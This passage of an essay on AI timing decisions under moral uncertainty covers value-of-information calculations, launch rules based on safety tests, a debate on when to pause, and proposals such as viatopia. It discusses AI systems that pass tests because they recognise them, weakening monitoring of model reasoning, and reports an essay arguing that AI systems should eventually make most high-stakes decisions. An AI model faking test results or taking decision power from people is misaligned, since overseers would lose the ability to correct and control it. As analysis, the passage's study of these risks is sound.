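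She could instead hold off while people study which view is right. If the answer is Ana's, she then builds, and if it is Ben's, she lets the halt run its full thirty years. On Ben's view the wait costs nothing, because it is simply the start of the halt. On Ana's view, the gap between building now and halting is about 1.2 billion expected deaths, and each year of waiting adds about 56 million, or 4.7 points. (To keep things simple, the risk stays at 10% unless the halt runs its course.) If the research is certain to find the right answer after *T* years, waiting is worth

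0.6 × (100 − 4.7*T*) + 0.4 × 100 = 100 − 2.8*T*,

which is more than 60 as long as *T* is below about 14 years.

Research into ethics is not certain to give the right answer. The next table shows the longest wait she should accept if the research is right only some of the time.

| How often the research is right | Longest acceptable wait |
|---|---|
| Always | 14 years |
| 90% | 12 years |
| 80% | 9 years |
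| 70% | 5 years |
| 60% or less | None |

At 60%, following the research would make her no more likely to be right than backing Ana's view today.

The example uses a general formula given by MacAskill and colleagues, in which the value of new information is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision you would make with it minus that of the decision you would make without it. Information that could not change your choice is therefore worth nothing, except perhaps for the peace of mind it brings. Economists have long applied this formula to facts such as tomorrow's weather. MacAskill and colleagues extend it to "moral information", which is any argument, experience or intuition that ought to change your credence in a basic moral claim.

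In one case, the head of a foundation has $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or a campaign to get hens out of cages. She is 99% sure that the hens' living conditions don't matter. If she is wrong, the campaign would do 38 times as much good as the nets. She should buy the nets if she has to choose now, but she should be willing to spend up to 27% of her fixed budget to learn the truth first. If the answer she gets will be right only 90% of the time, she should spend up to 18.5%. At 75% accuracy, the limit falls to 2.9%. At 70% it is zero, because she should buy the nets even if the answer is that the hens' conditions matter.

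That steep fall should worry an AI planner, since nobody knows how often moral philosophy gets things right. MacAskill and colleagues suggest a rough estimate based on how often study has changed your mind and how much difference the change made. They admit that people sometimes change their minds too readily. They add that information is worth more when the stakes are higher, and that foundations and governments rarely spend money on moral questions.

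The value of further moral research also depends on the planner's decision rule. When we counted everything in life-years, she preferred the halt to the late pause at any credence in longtermism above one in 8,000. To lower her credence from 40% to below that level, research favouring the person-affecting view would have to be right more than 99.98% of the time. If the research were less reliable, she would choose the halt regardless of the findings. A planner who accepts the fanatical calculation therefore has almost no reason to keep studying ethics, while one who normalizes the views may have good reason to study for years.

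### What waiting uses up

The planner can't settle the question just by avoiding whatever she can't undo. Nobody can undo extinction, and a permanent dictatorship or a ban that nobody can lift would be nearly as final. Ordinary deaths are also irreversible, and at Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day, about 124 million people would die during a two-year inquiry into ethics. A planner who calls the wait "reversible" has already partly taken Ben's side, because on Ana's view those people are most of what is at stake.

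The wait could also become permanent. Ana would score a permanent halt at −500, because all eight billion people now alive would eventually die, and Ben would score it at about −1,100, because nearly the whole future would be lost. In the two-stage example, waiting five years for a certain answer is worth 86 points, compared with 60 for building now. A 3% chance of a permanent halt would cancel that advantage.

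Every plan closes off something.

| Plan | What the planner can still choose later | What she can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Any other plan, if she can lift the halt | People who die while it lasts |
| Late pause | A launch or a longer pause | A world where nobody has built the system |
| Diffusion | Stricter or looser rules | Models that people have already copied |
| Race | Very little after the launch | Whatever a failed launch destroys |

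The halt leaves the most plans available, but more people die while the planner decides than under any other option. The late pause gives up an advantage that supporters of a halt care about, because a finished system is much easier to steal or copy than one that nobody has built.

### A launch rule instead of a launch date

In Bostrom's basic timing model, the planner knows how dangerous the system is and chooses a launch date. Later in the paper, he assumes instead that she doesn't know the risk when the dangerous capability arrives. She thinks it is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%.

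Safety work then reduces the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Researchers test the system each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk of causing a catastrophe. At Bostrom's assumed rates of safety progress, the first test comes after about two months and the second after about seven.

We can work out what the planner should believe after the second test.

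| Results so far | Average risk |
|---|---|
| No tests | 32% |
| Two passes | 13% |
| Two failures | 56% |

With any fixed launch date, she would act the same way in each of these cases. She does better with a rule of launching if the results are good enough and continuing to work if they aren't.

Bostrom finds the best such rule numerically for each of his scenarios. It usually involves a short delay, to take advantage of the period when safety work is fastest and tests come most often. The launch typically comes within a year or two if the system was fairly safe to begin with, and later if it was very dangerous. He finds that a planner with tests has a better expected outcome than one with the same initial doubts but no tests, sometimes because testing brings the launch forward and sometimes because it lowers the risk at launch.

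Bostrom attributes the small size of the improvement to the tests in his model being infrequent and insensitive. They can usually expose a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Ben would wait decades to cut the risk from 20% to 10%, so he would still have most of his reasons for a halt. Bostrom adds that real tests might help more than his model allows, because researchers could also learn from them what to work on next.

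### Systems that suspect a test

The calculation assumes that a dangerous system behaves the same way in a test as it would after launch. A system that suspected it was being tested might behave well only until the test ended.

A harmless model might notice that a scenario looks artificial, so a model that suspects a test isn't necessarily behaving well because of it. But the planner can't tell from a pass whether a model is harmless or behaved well only because it suspected a test. Suppose that in half the cases where a system would have failed, it recognizes the test and passes. Two passes would then leave an average risk of 24% instead of 13%. If dangerous systems always recognized the test, the average risk would be 32%, the same as with no tests.

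A failed test would be just as alarming as before, since a system gains nothing by pretending to be dangerous. So tests could still give the planner a reason to stop a launch, even when they no longer gave her much reason to approve one. A launch rule that assumed systems don't fake their results would be too permissive, and she would need to require more passed tests or other kinds of evidence, such as a direct examination of how the system works inside.

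Monitoring systems while they work also provides evidence, but it is getting harder. Developers often have one AI model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes out while planning them. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the British government's pre-release tests of new models indicate that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

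### Pausing to think, now or later

A pause could also give people time to think about morality. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, an online discussion of essays by the research group Forethought on how good the future could be, Wei Dai argued for pausing immediately. He thinks many chances to improve the future come early in the AI transition, and that we will lose them permanently if we don't pause. He would use the time to study what makes philosophical reasoning reliable, and to persuade AI companies to consider building systems that are morally uncertain and want to do what is right.

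Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, would rather have an international pause in two years than one now. By then AI could do much of the thinking during it, which he guesses might make the pause ten times as useful. He thinks the world's willingness to pause is limited, so the timing matters. He also thinks a pause shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful. He called these thoughts tentative, and he supports efforts to make a pause more likely.

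Dai asked why there could be only one pause, arguing that an early one would create the machinery and the precedent for another. Davidson accepted that this might happen, but replied that people might be less willing to agree to a second pause if they saw nothing concrete come out of the first.

Dai and Davidson disagree mainly about how good AI will be at philosophy. Dai points out that developers train AI systems on huge amounts of data or with feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy offers little of either. He expects AI to speed up mathematics, programming, science and the manipulation of people much more than philosophy. AI might even slow philosophy down, by producing plausible bad arguments or by flattering people into believing their own. Davidson answers that science has to wait for experiments, whereas philosophy needs only thought. He therefore expects AI to help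 philosophy more than science, but less than mathematics and programming.

Each side has some evidence. The gap that Kapoor and his colleagues see between checkable and open-ended tasks supports Dai. But MacAskill told Rob Wiblin, in an interview recorded in February 2026, that ChatGPT had enormously boosted his own philosophical work. It helped him formalize the mathematical side of a new theory of population ethics, which he said would have been beyond his training. The help was real, but it came in the part of philosophy where people can check the answer.

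Dai's case for pausing immediately depends on AI making moral thinking worse, or on people making lasting decisions before a later pause begins. If AI simply didn't help with philosophy, people could think just as well during a later pause as they can now. The risk that AI makes moral thinking worse is serious because, in the two-stage example, research that is right 60% of the time or less isn't worth any wait. An AI adviser that told everyone what they wanted to hear could easily push accuracy below that level. Before relying on a late pause for reflection, a planner should at least check whether philosophers who work with AI change their minds for reasons they still accept a year later.

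### Handing the decision to AI systems

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest essay for Forethought, proposes that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions themselves, rather than only advise, because they could become more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. The essay argues that these systems should keep examining their values, because building them to preserve ours would be like an ancient society fixing its own morality for all time.

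The essay sets six conditions for handing decisions over to AI systems. There should be strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming. They should be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, and stable enough that their preferences change only for good reasons. They should be intelligent enough for the decisions we give them and should already have done well in smaller jobs, such as running a company.

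These systems would follow the moral truth if there is one. Otherwise they would act as a moral parliament, giving each view seats according to how many people would hold it after ideal reflection. The author guesses that this compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody steers by any moral view would achieve less than a tenth of the compromise's value.

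One objection is that this would take power away from humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds may be digital, so denying them a say would disenfranchise far more beings. People could also keep the solar system and let the AI systems direct the rest of the universe. Ana and Ben could both accept this, since Ana cares about people who live here and Ben cares mainly about what happens over billions of years. The patriot would like it less, because no country would be in charge.

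Humans could stay in control and take advice from AI systems, but the essay compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. The comparison assumes that the AI systems have better moral judgment than humans, which is the hardest part to establish. We know Carlsen is better because he wins, but ethics has no comparable measure. The essay suggests surveying professional philosophers and designing benchmarks. But philosophers might wrongly reject a system that understood ethics better than they do, and a system that was only persuasive might pass.

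Another danger is that whoever can retrain the systems would hold all the power after the handover. Bentham's Bulldog suggests acting only when models from several companies agree, with investigators checking for collusion. This protection depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no moral question wrongly a fifth of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong only about 1.5% of the time. If they all learned the same errors from the same human writing, a unanimous answer is still wrong 20% of the time, and checking for collusion would not reveal the problem.

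The essay argues that handing over power is no riskier than keeping it, because humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. It recommends a legal procedure for taking power back, at least if the handover comes early. But that procedure would work only as long as the AI systems obeyed it, and we would need it most if their values had gone wrong. People who keep control this year can still hand it over next year, so a planner who is unsure has good reason to start with advice from AI systems. Bentham's Bulldog also wants a period of consultation first, but worries that measures to prevent a handover in the short term could prevent it permanently.

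### Viatopia

Someone who doesn't know which future is best can still aim for a good position from which to find out. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) calls this position a viatopia, a halfway stage from which a society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody there knows yet which future that is. MacAskill compares it to a good education, which gives more options to a teenager who doesn't yet know what career to choose.

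He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians design an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have usually found their designs appalling. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one at a time. That works well in ordinary politics, but during the AI transition many huge problems may arrive together, and people will need a way to decide which to tackle first.

The essay lists things that would be useful whatever a society's aims, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It adds conditions for choosing well, such as keeping many futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and arranging debate so that better arguments win over time. One version of this approach is the "long reflection" that MacAskill and Ord proposed earlier, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then works out what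 a flourishing society would be.

Talking to Wiblin, MacAskill compared the task to America's Constitutional Convention, which settled how people would make decisions and left later generations room to experiment. He wants power to be widely distributed because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and be unlikely to improve them once nobody dared to disagree. He also thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than a project run by one country, because any one democracy might become authoritarian but they probably wouldn't all do so. This counts against the race plan if a single country carries it out, though a coalition could race too.

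Most of the moral views we have considered could support most of MacAskill's list, but they would disagree about what to give up when its items conflict. He faults protopians for being unable to say whether to speed up AI to get cures or slow it down to gain wisdom, but his own list, which he calls provisional, doesn't settle that either. Ana would object to a way station that lasted a century unless its medicine kept people alive until it ended.

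MacAskill also wants the arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, while keeping many futures open. A pause with a fixed end date, which legislators could renew, would give up some stability to keep the choice open. An agency that nobody could abolish would be more stable but leave less room to change course, and it could make a pause permanent, which both Ana and Ben would regard as a disaster.
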